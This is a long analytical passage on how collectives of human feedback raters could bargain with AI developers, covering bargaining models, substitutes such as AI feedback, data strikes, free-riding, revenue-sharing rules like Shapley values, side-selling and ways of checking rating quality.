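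Suppose an hour of feedback is worth $120 to a developer, an equally good substitute costs $60, and contributors could earn $20 elsewhere. At a price of p, the developer saves 60 − p compared with buying the substitute, and the contributor gains p − 20. The product of these gains, (60 − p)(p − 20), is largest at $40, where each side gains $20. If no substitute exists, the developer gains 120 − p instead, and the price that maximizes the product rises to $70.

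A single rater with many identical rivals gets only about $20, though the work is as valuable as before, because the developer could instead hire another rater who would accept just over $20.

Organising therefore raises the price only as far as it removes the buyer's substitutes. Each extra dollar that the substitute costs raises the price by 50 cents, until the substitute costs $120 and is no longer worth buying. Before that point, the value of the work to the developer has no effect on the price. This limits how useful the data valuation tools that Vincent, Prewitt and Li want researchers to build would be in bargaining. A collective that can prove its ratings are worth $120 an hour still gets $40 if the developer can buy equivalent ratings for $60.

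A substitute can lower the price without being as good as human feedback. If AI feedback equivalent to an hour of human feedback costs $1 and is worth $90 to the developer, the developer gains $89. An equally good substitute, worth $120, would produce the same gain at a price of $31. The equal split then gives a price of $25.50.

The equal split is an assumption. In Rubinstein bargaining, which the survey also covers, the two sides take turns making offers, and each rejection causes a costly delay. The side that loses less by waiting gets more. If the raters lose three times as much as the developer by waiting, relative to what is at stake, they receive about a quarter of the $40 joint gain and the price falls from $40 to $30. A strike fund would help the raters, as would holding the talks in the weeks before a planned training run.

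Economists also disagree about how a substitute affects the price. The $40 figure assumes that the developer can use the substitute while the dispute lasts. If the developer could only switch permanently, its threat to leave would only cap the price. The raters would ask for $70, the developer would refuse to pay more than $60, and they would settle at about $60. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested both predictions in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and the price cap fitted their subjects' behaviour better. But developers can buy feedback from several vendors at once, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for this market.

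| What the developer could use instead | Price if it can use this during the dispute | Price if it can only switch for good |
|---|---|---|
| Identical raters at $20 | $20 | $20 |
| AI feedback worth $90 at a cost of $1 | $25.50 | $31 |
| Equally good work at $60 | $40 | $60 |
| Nothing | $70 | $70 |

The collective's own costs come out of the same gain. If stewards, checks and sales cost $5 an hour, the lowest acceptable price rises from $20 to $25. If the buyer's substitute costs $60, the price becomes $42.50, and members keep $37.50 after costs. If the substitute is the AI feedback in the table, members keep only $23, and they would be worse off than selling alone if the collective cost more than $11 an hour to run.

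### What the developer can use instead

A buyer's most obvious substitute for a collective is another vendor. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) shows in a formal model that when several platforms hold data about the same person, each one's data makes the others' less valuable, so they sell at lower prices. Vendors of feedback compete in a similar way because they recruit from the same pools of people. A collective of 1,000 raters would be about 3% of the 30,000 people who work for Mercor each week, and Mercor has millions more registered. If those 1,000 stopped work, Mercor could probably replace them within days.

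A collective has more leverage when its members' skill is rare. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 hours a week from Finnish tax lawyers, and lawyers outside the collective can supply only 400. The developer has no human substitute for the other 600 hours, so their price can approach $70 an hour. If outsiders could supply all 1,000 hours, the collective would have almost no leverage. It may therefore gain little leverage from its first few hundred members and a great deal from the last fifty, who leave too few outsiders to do all the work. Members who defect make that leverage harder to keep, as a later section discusses.

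Competition from workers in other countries weakens a collective most on tasks that need only general knowledge and fluent English. Suppose the collective's members could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If a vendor can deliver equally good comparisons from abroad for $15 an hour, no price suits both the buyer and the collective. If the foreign work is worth $20 an hour less because the raters don't know local law or slang, the buyer would pay the collective up to $35, and the collective can get $27.50, halfway between $20 and $35. A collective could remove this competition by recruiting abroad, but members who could earn $5 an hour elsewhere would disagree with those who could earn $20 about which offers to accept.

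AI feedback differs from a rival vendor because it is made partly from human work. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models a platform that needs a certain amount of content in several fields and can buy it from people or generate it. The AI costs almost nothing to run, but it learns from what people have made, and each additional piece improves it less. Under these assumptions, the platform always buys some human work in every field. A union selling for all creators weakens the platform's power over prices, so the platform earns no more than it would by dealing with creators separately, and usually less.

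The guaranteed amount of human work can be very small. In one simulation of the model, human production in a field stays close to zero because the AI learns enough from work in another field. The guarantee also follows almost directly from the assumption that the first small amount of human work is very cheap to make and very useful for training. The model is about content that people read or watch, whereas a developer that buys ratings may stop needing people for a task once its AI judges as well as they do. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that synthetic data can replace part of what people supply but not the variety needed for unusual cases and new fields, which suggests that a collective should look for leverage in supplying that variety.

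### When one person's answers predict another's

Developers buy preference data to learn what people in general would choose, so they benefit when raters resemble one another. This weakens the bargaining position of any rater who holds out. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) examines what happens to one person who withholds their data while everyone else shares theirs. Economists call the effect of the others' sharing on that person a data externality.

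*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two users to show how one person's sale of data can lower the price of another's. A platform would pay up to 1 for full information about each user. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells. If the two users are almost identical, her data also reveals nearly everything about the second user, who then has almost no privacy left to protect and will sell his own data for almost nothing. His sale also reveals nearly everything about her, so her price drops to about zero too.

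The effect is strong even when the two people are not exactly alike. If the correlation between them is 0.9 and the data contains no errors, either person's data reveals 0.9², or 81%, of what the platform wants to know about the other. Each has only the remaining 19% to sell. In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem.

Raters sell their time, and giving up an hour is the same burden whether or not other people have answered. The externality is instead on the buyer's side, because the value of one rater's answer to the developer depends on how many others answer. Suppose again that 1,000 raters judge the same pair of answers and 73% prefer A. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true share, is 1.4 percentage points. It rises to only 1.5 points if 100 randomly chosen raters refuse to take part, but to 4.4 points if 900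 refuse, which the developer might notice. One rater's refusal therefore makes almost no difference to the developer, even though the 1,000 answers together are worth a lot.

Data externalities are therefore a reason to organise, provided that the collective includes most of the people whose answers could be used to predict its members' answers. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which an intermediary removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. That might protect privacy, but it would make preference data nearly useless, because developers pay for a rater's choices to learn what other people would prefer.

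Research on data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company, gives some idea of how many people are needed. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, using two sets of real ratings. In the smaller set, a strike by 30% of users (about 1,800 people) removed half of the benefit of personalised recommendations. In the other set, which was 20 times larger, a strike by 30% of users (41,400 people) removed 37% of the benefit. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix subscribers at about 55 million people.

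Those figures overstate what raters could achieve. Much of the damage fell on the strikers themselves, who no longer received personal recommendations. Users who did not strike lost 25% of the benefit in the smaller set but only 4% in the larger one, where the remaining ratings contained most of the same patterns. In the larger set, 77% of users had to strike to hurt the others as much as a strike by 30% did in the smaller set. Most of a developer's paying customers are not its raters, so the 4% loss is the better guide to a strike in which raters delete their past work.

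Strikes by similar people did more harm to others like them. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the other women lost about four times as large a share of their good recommendations as everyone else did. For users under 18, the share was nine times as large. Vincent, Hecht and Sen suspected that groups with unusual tastes have the most concentrated effect, but the correlation they found was moderate and disappeared when they compared ranks, so a few extreme groups may explain it. If the pattern holds for feedback, 200 Welsh-speaking nurses would have more leverage over a chatbot's medical advice in Welsh than 2,000 general raters would have over its advice in English. The nurses' strike would also do the most harm to other Welsh speakers.

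### Old labels and new judgements

A developer can also fall back on old comparisons, which cost nothing more to use, and on the clicks its users keep supplying for free. Free data released by others can also weaken a collective's position. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* gives the example of writers negotiating with an AI company when a research group releases a large collection of free textbooks on the same subjects. The price of the writers' work could drop to zero. The post calls this "accidental scabbing", after "scabs", people who work during a strike.

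How long a stockpile of feedback lasts depends on how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose that changes in the developer's model halve the usefulness of old comparisons every month, while rubrics take a year to lose half of theirs. After three months without deliveries, the comparisons would have an eighth of their original usefulness and the rubrics 84%. People who write rubrics have rarer skills than people who compare answers, but their work also leaves the developer with a reserve that lasts longer in a strike.

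The same post concludes that collectives are often better off selling a continuing flow of data, which they can stop, than trying to revoke data that a buyer has already used. For raters, this would mean delivering small batches often and refusing to build up a large stock in advance. Developers have an interest in stockpiling before a renewal date, so a sudden increase in orders may mean that one is preparing for a dispute.

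RadicalxChange, a foundation that Prewitt works with, is more optimistic about stocks of data. Its *Sectoral Data Bargaining* argues that people can rebuild bargaining power by jointly producing and controlling datasets that exist nowhere else. This could work for recordings or archives that the collective never hands over completely. It is poorly suited to comparisons of model outputs, because the only developer with much use for them receives a copy of them all.

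Raters who cannot hurt a large developer might still help its competitor. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, call this "conscious data contribution" and point out that diminishing returns work in the contributors' favor. A thousand hours of feedback that a large developer would barely miss could greatly improve a small developer's model. Raters would have to offer new work rather than their old comparisons. The small developer would have to pay them at least their $20, and its improved model would have to take enough customers from the large developer to matter.

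*Data Leverage* also discusses data poisoning, the deliberate supply of false data, which can do damage with far fewer participants than a strike needs. A rater who did this would cheat a paying customer and might break the law. Poisoning would also destroy the reputation for reliable work that the collective needs to sell anything.

### Cartels, small developers and automation

An organisation of sellers that removes every substitute is a cartel in economic terms. A later section covers how competition law treats it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li concede in a footnote that organised labour could create "labor cartel" conditions that are unhealthy for markets, but their main reply is that buyers already have too much power. The worked example partly supports them. At $70 the developer still gains $50 an hour, so it buys the same number of hours, and the higher price only moves money from the developer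 to the raters.

The harm is greater when the collective charges everyone the same price. A small developer that values an hour of work at $50 would buy at $20 but not at $70, and the raters would lose that work. Negotiating separately with each developer would avoid this. If no substitute is available, splitting the gains equally gives a price of $35 for the small developer and $70 for the large one. Charging different prices normally fails if the customer who pays less can resell to the one who pays more, but comparisons of a small developer's answers are of limited use to anyone else. The collective would need to ban the resale of rubrics. Vincent, Prewitt and Li suggest a similar approach for data in general, with a free licence for everyone except the market leaders.

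Some increase in costs seems unavoidable, and the Data Leverage post accepts that AI companies would pay more in the short term. It also warns that rules adopted only in the United States would push training into other countries. A developer might recover part of the cost by buying directly from the collective. In the model by Ai and colleagues, a revenue-maximising platform does at least as well buying from a union as from a broker who promises a fixed quantity before recruiting anyone. Their broker makes no profit, while the vendor Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, so the comparison may understate what a developer could save by leaving out the vendor. But the comparison also leaves out the cost of running the union.

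The most serious objection is that higher pay speeds up automation. A developer that buys a million hours a year pays $20 million more at $40 an hour than at $20, so it could justify spending up to that much more each year on replacing raters. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, however, expect machine learning to make data workers more productive and to create new kinds of data jobs. The growth of rubric writing fits that expectation, but a person who compares answers for a living may not be able to write a rubric for a tax lawyer's work.

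Raters' jobs also depend on how well they judge. AI feedback costs $1 an hour, less than a rater at either price, so developers must be hiring people because they judge better on some tasks. In the example, the developer prefers AI feedback to a $20 rater once the AI's work is worth more than $101 an hour, and to a $40 rater once it is worth more than $81. A collective that had fixed its price at $40 for two years would therefore lose the work once the AI's work was worth more than $81 an hour. A collective that renegotiated every few months could keep the work for longer by accepting lower and lower pay.

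Some unions have bargained over the use of AI that could replace their members' work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The Guild represents most of the experienced screenwriters whom the big American studios could hire, and it had just been on strike for almost five months. To win such a clause, raters would need a collective that represented a similar share of their field. They would also be asking for more than the writers did, because developers buy ratings partly to train the models that could replace the raters, whereas studios buy scripts to make films.

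## Free-riding and the division of revenue

Suppose a collective of 1,000 raters has negotiated a rate of $42.50 an hour with a developer, and members keep $37.50 after the collective deducts $5 for costs. One member clicks through comparisons without reading them and gets the same pay as everyone else. A rater who never joined gets the new rate from the vendor without paying dues. Another member sells hours to the developer privately and avoids the $5 deduction. The developer trains a second model on ratings it bought for the first.

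The problems that people tend to call free-riding each need their own remedy. Checking members' work doesn't prevent private sales, and a fee for non-members doesn't stop a buyer from copying data.

### Why people leave the effort to others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. Suppose a campaign to raise pay by $2 an hour for all 1,000 raters on a project would cost each of them $50. If each works 200 hours, together they would spend $50,000 and gain $400,000. But if one rater's participation raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, she would spend $50 for an expected gain of 40 cents.

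Olson thought small groups could escape free-riding, since one member may gain enough to pay for everything alone. A large group needs compulsion or "selective incentives", benefits that only members receive. The American Medical Association, for instance, attracted doctors with its journal and help in malpractice suits, and could then lobby for the whole profession.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom was less pessimistic. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described Swiss villagers, Spanish irrigators and others who had shared pastures and canals for centuries under rules they made themselves. The arrangements that lasted mostly met eight conditions:

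- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that let users organise
- in large systems, small groups nested within bigger ones

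The shared resource that members of a feedback collective can deplete is the developer's trust in their work, rather than the ratings themselves, because a few careless raters can lower the price for everyone. Ostrom's conditions for managing a shared resource would be hard to meet. Spanish farmers who shared irrigation water could see a neighbour take it out of turn and would still be living beside him in twenty years, whereas raters work alone, rarely know one another and may leave after a few weeks. Nesting, in which small groups operate within a larger one, looks more feasible. A collective could be divided into groups of perhaps 40 people who share a language or profession and check each other's work.

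### When the reward is the model itself

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together, usually without pooling their raw data. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, assume that participants pay for their own data, want an accurate model and receive no money. They show that if everyone gets the joint model regardless of contribution, only the participant with the lowest costs supplies any data, and only as much as it would have collected alone, an outcome they call "catastrophic free-riding".

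Suppose ten members each value a model trained on m data points at 10,000(1 − 1/m). One of them can produce a data point at a cost of 1, and the others at slightly more. Each additional point adds about 10,000/m² to the model's value for each member, so the cheapest producer stops at 100 points, where that gain has fallen to 1. The other nine produce no data, because another point would cost any of them more than they would gain from it, but each still gets a model worth 9,900. An additional point is worth about 100,000/m² to all ten together, so the group would do best to continue to about 316 points.

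"Catastrophic" overstates the harm in this case. Stopping at 100 loses the group about 470 out of a possible 99,370, or half a percent, because the later data points add so little. Free-riding is much more damaging when no member has enough to gain from supplying data alone. If a data point costs 6,000, nobody supplies any, because no additional point is worth more than 5,000 to a single member. Yet four points would cost 24,000 and be worth 75,000 to the ten members together.

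Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan propose tying the quality of the model each participant receives to the amount of data it supplies. A participant that supplies no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Each data point beyond that amount brings an improvement worth slightly more than the cost of producing the point, until the participant receives the full joint model. If all ten members can produce data at a cost of 1, each supplies about 195 points, for a total of 1,949.

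That is six times the efficient amount, yet each member's net benefit is 9,800, the same as when working alone, and nine of them do worse than under free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues set out to maximise data and point out that the surplus goes to the model's end users. A collective run for its members could use a cruder rule and give the joint model only to those who supply 32 points. Each member would then net about 9,937 and have no reason to leave.

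The theorem applies well to members who will use the model, such as hospitals that build a diagnostic tool together or translators who train a reward model for their own language. It applies poorly to paid raters, because they don't benefit from the developer's model when someone else does the rating, and they earn nothing if they supply nothing. Paid raters can instead free-ride by leaving unpaid duties to others, such as reading contracts, sitting on committees and refusing work during a dispute.

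### Equal shares, tasks and hours

Splitting revenue equally is the easiest method to administer but also the easiest to abuse. In a pool of 1,000 people, a member who skips an hour of work worth $40 loses four cents. Paying per task removes the temptation to skip work, but it rewards speed and makes each rater bear the loss when a task takes longer than expected or the buyer rejects the work.

In *CrowdCO-OP*, Fan, Gadiraju and Checco (2020) tested pooled pay with 250 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in five groups of 50. In some groups, the pay for every completed task went into a common pool, which the researchers divided according to the time each person had worked. When workers could see the price of each task, those in the pool completed 3,456 tasks with 87% accuracy, and those paid per task completed 3,688 with 83% accuracy. Across the whole experiment, pooling had no statistically significant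 effect on either the number of tasks completed or accuracy. Workers in the pool cheated less, submitting 95 tasks in under a second each, compared with 575 among those paid per task. This is because someone who finishes instantly earns almost nothing from a pool divided by time.

The researchers found nobody who committed the opposite abuse of working slowly and badly. But they approved and paid for all work, so bad answers never cost the pool money. Half of the participants also spent less than half an hour on the platform, which is hardly enough time to learn how to exploit a pool or to become annoyed with people who do.

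A time-based pool may also lose its best members. If a fast rater earns $30 an hour alone and a slow one earns $10, a pool pays them $20 each. The fast rater has good reason to leave, and if they do, the slow one goes back to earning $10. Fan and colleagues recognise this and suggest extra pay for excellent or experienced workers.

### Paying for what each person adds

Some raters' judgements improve a model more than others'. A collective can account for this by paying each member their Shapley value, which is the average value they add across every order in which the members could have joined. Suppose raters A and B hold the same information, worth 60 to the developer, and C holds different information worth 40. C adds 40 in any order. A and B each add 60 in the half of the orders where they join before the other, and nothing in the rest. A and B therefore receive 30 each, and C receives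 40.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows the flaw in paying each person what the group would lose without them. A and B would get nothing, because each could replace the other, even though their information is worth 60. The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the whole sum, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to those who add nothing, and gives each person the same total whether the group divides two payments separately or together.

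This way of dividing the revenue has a weakness when information is easy to copy. If A registers a second account with the same information, three accounts share the 60, so A receives 40 and B's share falls to 20. If A had nine accounts, A would receive 54.

Other rules have the same weakness. The table adds the assumption that A completed 50 tasks, B 30 and C 20, and that A resubmits all 50 from the second account.

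| How the collective divides 100 | A, B and C with one account each | After A opens a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per account | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 |
| By number of tasks | 50, 30, 20 | 67, 20, 13 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30, 40 | 40, 20, 40 |
| Banzhaf value | 30, 30, 40 | 30, 15, 40 |

The Shapley value at least protects C, whose information A cannot copy. The Banzhaf value averages a member's contribution over all possible groups instead of all orders. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists it among the rules under which members can't earn more by copying. Under this rule, A gains nothing from the second account in the example, but B still loses half of her pay, and 15 of the 100 goes to nobody.

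These formulas cannot distinguish a copied rating from an honest one that happens to match. If 730 of 1,000 raters independently prefer the same answer, a rule that penalises similarity would underpay them for being typical. Checking that each account belongs to a different person seems a better defence than refining the formula.

Organisations can also increase their share by splitting up. Suppose two raters in one collective hold the same information as an independent rater. A developer that treats the collective as a single contributor pays it 30 of the 60, but if the collective splits into two companies, they get 40 between them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They propose adding up the values of the individual data points in each group, so that the collective receives 40 however it organises itself. This removes the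 gain from splitting up existing data, but does not stop anyone from adding copies.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. An exact calculation requires training a reward model for every possible group of contributors, and the number of groups that 1,000 raters can form has 302 digits. Lee and colleagues offer a much faster approximation, but the number of training runs still grows at least in proportion to the number of data points, so 60,000 comparisons would still require many runs. The result also depends on the test used to measure the improvement, so Welsh speakers will appear to have added nothing if the developer's test contains no Welsh.

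The method is more practical when there are few sources. *Compensation Design* (2026) gives the example of Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, which estimates Shapley values to pay publishers and creators when agents use their work. An answer that draws on ten sources involves only 1,024 possible groups. A feedback collective could use such estimates to divide income among a dozen languages or professions, then pay individuals by the hour with a bonus for quality. This would be less precise, but members could check their own pay.

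### Royalties and the buyer who reuses data

A royalty gives members a share of what the model earns later. Sriraman, Bragg and Kulkarni (2017) proposed in *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* that workers accept lower pay in exchange for part-ownership of the system they train. They surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and reported that these workers would give up 25% of their earnings for an investment in the future performance of a machine learning system.

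The survey is weak evidence for that figure. According to Co-op News' *Could Amazon Mechanical Turk workers own artificial intelligence technology*, it had 31 respondents, mainly in the United States. Nearly half said they would give up some immediate earnings for a 50% chance of receiving twice that amount. A worker who gave up $5 would get either $10 or nothing, and so would break even on average. Many cautious people would refuse that bet, so the interest is notable, but more than half of the respondents evidently didn't share it. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points in either direction. Workers also wouldn't know the odds of receiving real royalties.

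RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, which would treat a trained model as a kind of company and give the people who supplied data equity in proportion to their contribution. Members would then profit from reuse instead of having to prevent it. But somebody would have to measure the contributions, which involves all the difficulties of the Shapley value, and work out how much profit one model makes when its developer sells many. A share of revenue would be easier to verify than a share of profits, since a developer can move costs between products.

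Tracking the data is another difficulty. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the existing licences contained errors. Data also tends to lose its details of origin and consent when someone copies it. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals that Jia and colleagues collected had a public revenue figure, which was $2,500. Lump-sum deals are more common, such as News Corp's for roughly $250 million over five years. They object that these deals leave the seller no financial reason to maintain the data or look for misuse.

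A lump sum may still be the better choice for comparisons that go out of date within months, provided the price covers the reuse the collective expects. Royalties make more sense for rubrics, which developers can use for longer. *A Marketplace for Data* avoids copying by giving buyers predictions, not the underlying data, much like a collective that charges for scores from its own reward model. Its design does not account for buyers who would pay more to keep the data from their rivals.

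Royalties might also change what members want. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated content trained on it. Without compensation, the platform has to price the creators' work low enough that the weaker one still finds customers, because otherwise she would leave and withdraw her training data. Once the platform shares its AI revenue, she stays for that income even if nobody buys her work. The platform then raises the price of the creators' work, and all of her customers switch to AI-generated content. Both creators are better off financially, while consumers and the platform are worse off.

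Raters do not sell anything to the public, so the result about prices doesn't apply to them directly. But a rater with a royalty would similarly lose less from automation, and might resist it less. Luo and colleagues also find that equal shares keep a displaced creator on the platform even if her data adds little, whereas shares weighted by contribution may not cover her costs. A collective that needs nearly everyone in a profession to join might therefore have to pay some members more than their data is worth.

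### Private sales

Side-selling is tempting because the developer and the member can both gain from it. When the developer pays the collective $42.50 and the member receives $37.50, a private deal at $40 leaves each $2.50 better off. If everyone did this, nobody would pay for the negotiators, members would compete with one another again, and the price would fall back towards $20.

Members are most tempted to deal with the developer on their own during a stoppage. If the developer has no other source of Finnish tax lawyers and an hour of their work is worth $120 to it, it can offer $100 an hour to a lawyer who is earning nothing. That is more than the $70 her colleagues are demanding.

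*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) analyses how such sales harm other workers. In its model, a firm records its employees' work and can train an AI on the records to fall back on if wage talks fail. If workers own their records individually, the data externality returns, and one worker's sale weakens the others. If the records are also perfect substitutes, workers receive none of the gains from AI, however well they bargain. Collective ownership solves this problem in the model because the firm loses all the records if talks fail. Cullen, Li and Li acknowledge that they leave out frictions within the union, which would include side-selling.

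Their survey suggests that these frictions would be serious. Among employees who had learned that workplace records can train AI, 70% supported a right to negotiate over and sell their own data, making it the most popular of three policies, ahead of collective sale. A later version of the study offered participants a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who learned that their answers could train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The remaining 59% of the informed group accepted, but they had made no promise to anyone, and members of a collective might feel more obliged to refuse.

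### Could a marketplace do the same job?

Mehta, Dawande and Mookerjee argued in *Can data cooperatives sustain themselves?* (2021) that online marketplaces can provide most of what cooperatives offer. A cooperative saves buyers the trouble of dealing with thousands of people, handles the contracts and turns raw data into something more valuable. Software can now do all this too. For example, advertisers once negotiated bulk contracts with publishers but now bid for individual advertising slots in real time. On this view, cooperatives survive only if they do something better than marketplaces. The paper recommends that they put privacy first, sell finished products such as analytics reports, build low-cost systems for tiny payments and share revenue fairly.

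The argument is strong on administration. Vendors such as Mercor already do this work, and a cooperative that did no more would have no obvious advantage. Mehta and colleagues also list bargaining power among the benefits of a cooperative, but do not explain how a marketplace would replace it. A marketplace can raise sellers' pay if many buyers compete for their work. With a handful of large developers and thousands of similar raters, it would mostly help buyers find the cheapest seller. It would also make side-selling easier, because a member could find a private buyer in minutes.

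The marketplace objection is therefore most serious for a collective without bargaining power. If the collective cannot raise the price, members have little reason to pay $5 an hour for it, unless they value its control over how developers use their work.

### Ways to hold a collective together

The most direct remedy for side-selling is an exclusive contract. In the 1920s, Kentucky tobacco growers pledged their crops to a cooperative, and a state law let it claim a $500 penalty from any warehouse that knowingly helped a member sell elsewhere. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Liberty Warehouse v. Burley Tobacco Growers* (1928). Penalising warehouses was practical because a few warehouses are easier to watch than thousands of growers. Raters' collectives could likewise ask developers to promise not to hire members privately, but this would be harder to enforce because a vendor can recruit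 a rater under a codename, while warehouses handle tobacco in the open.

A collective could also withhold part of members' pay until the contract ends, and keep it if they are caught side-selling. Suppose a member earns $7,500 for 200 hours at $37.50, and a private deal would bring in another $500. If the collective withholds 10%, or $750, side-selling doesn't pay as long as the member expects at least a two-thirds chance of being caught. But low-paid raters may be unable to wait for a tenth of their income, and exclusivity is hard to justify when the collective cannot offer steady work. A narrower promise, to refuse private offers from a developer while the collective is negotiating with it, would restrict members less and still protect the collective when it is most vulnerable.

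Selective benefits work without any policing. Raters cannot prove their experience because vendors are secretive, so a collective could certify that a member had completed, say, 300 hours of medical comparisons to a certain standard, without naming the client. Only members could get certificates, and those who cheated would lose future ones. Certification would cost little if the collective was already checking the quality of members' work. Loans between projects or legal help with unpaid wages might attract more people, but a new collective is unlikely to have the money for them.

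Entry rules help with careless work and duplicate accounts. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that pool sensitive data after adding random noise to protect their privacy. When members choose their own noise levels, they add too much, because each ignores the loss of accuracy for everyone else. If a central designer sets one level for all and people decide only whether to join, the result comes within a constant factor of the best possible outcome. Effort differs from privacy, but the comparison favours a common quality standard with voluntary membership over letting each member decide how careful to be.

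Strict entry rules weaken a collective's bargaining power because they leave more outsiders for the developer to hire. A collective may therefore do better to admit people easily, train them, and expel only those who repeatedly fail checks. This approach resembles Ostrom's advice on penalties.

Under a sector-wide agreement, the same minimum terms cover everyone who does the work, whether or not they belong to the collective, so developers gain nothing by replacing members with non-members. However, the agreement makes Olson's problem worse, because non-members get every benefit without paying dues. A compulsory fee towards the cost of bargaining would address this where the law allows one. Such agreements can survive with few paying members. In France, about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees, largely because the government extends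 them to whole industries. This would be harder for raters, because a French agreement would not bind a vendor that moved the work to Kenya.

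## Effects on the quality of feedback

A developer might be willing to pay a collective more than a vendor if the collective's members gave better feedback. But quality has several parts, and an organisation can improve one while making another worse.

| Part of quality | What a good rater does | How a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a known answer | Chooses correctly where a correct answer exists | Hide questions with known answers among ordinary ones |
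| Consistency | Makes the same choice when the same pair of answers comes up again | Repeat some pairs |
| Expertise | Notices errors that most people would miss | Ask a specialist to review a sample |
| Honest effort | Reads both answers and decides without asking a chatbot | Examine timing and typing records |
| Faithful disagreement | Reports their own preference even when most people have another | No direct check |

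### Why agreement is a poor measure

Buyers commonly judge quality by how often raters agree with one another or with an expert. That works for spelling mistakes, but when raters give preferences, their disagreement is often part of what the developer is paying to learn.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines part of a well-known set of preference data from Anthropic. Among the items on which people tended to disagree, it attributes only 2% to labelling mistakes and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds. In one example, a user wants a program that reads books aloud. One answer asks about the user's budget and the other recommends a product, and a reasonable person could prefer either. The percentages are approximate because they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

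Suppose that 1,000 raters judge the same pair of answers and 730 prefer A. Two raters picked at random agree about 61% of the time. If a collective trained its members until they all chose A, agreement would rise to 100%, and the reward model would be trained as if nobody preferred B. High agreement can also come from a shared bias. Lambert warns that raters tend to favour long answers, certain formatting and flattery, often for reasons that are not in their instructions.

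Careless ratings are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. If 200 of the 1,000 raters click at random, A's share falls from 73% to about 68%, just as it would if tastes were slightly more divided.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer both times. In its model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. If careful raters and the expert each have a 73% chance of preferring answer A, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 60.6% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 58.5% of the time. The buyer would need roughly 2,200 comparisons with the expert before that gap was twice the standard error. The gap is wider with repeated pairs. If a careful rater makes the same choice 95% of the time, the less careful one does so 86% of the time,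 and about 60 repeated pairs are enough to reach the same threshold.

Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert check would take 100 to 500 samples per rater on three of the four real datasets they examined. Their alternative, repeating pairs to see whether a rater answers consistently, would miss someone who always picks the longer answer. It also needs raters who stay, because each rater in the 60,000-comparison project judges only 60 pairs, and repeating 60 would double the work. A collective that kept members' records from one project to the next could spread the checks over thousands of comparisons, though a vendor could do this too.

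Hidden questions with known answers remain useful for catching raters who pay no attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions should have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary ones. In their experiment on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, these questions revealed more about raters' behaviour than the usual survey check of telling people to tick a particular box.

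### Higher pay

Higher pay is the most obvious change a collective would bring, and experiments on whether it improves the quality of work have had mixed results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found, while others received the extra dollar unconditionally. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus.

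In another part of the experiment, Ho and colleagues guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single typo. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it, apparently because fear of rejection had made people work harder. Members of a collective would want protection from arbitrary rejection, but this result suggests that the protection should come with a real standard of work.

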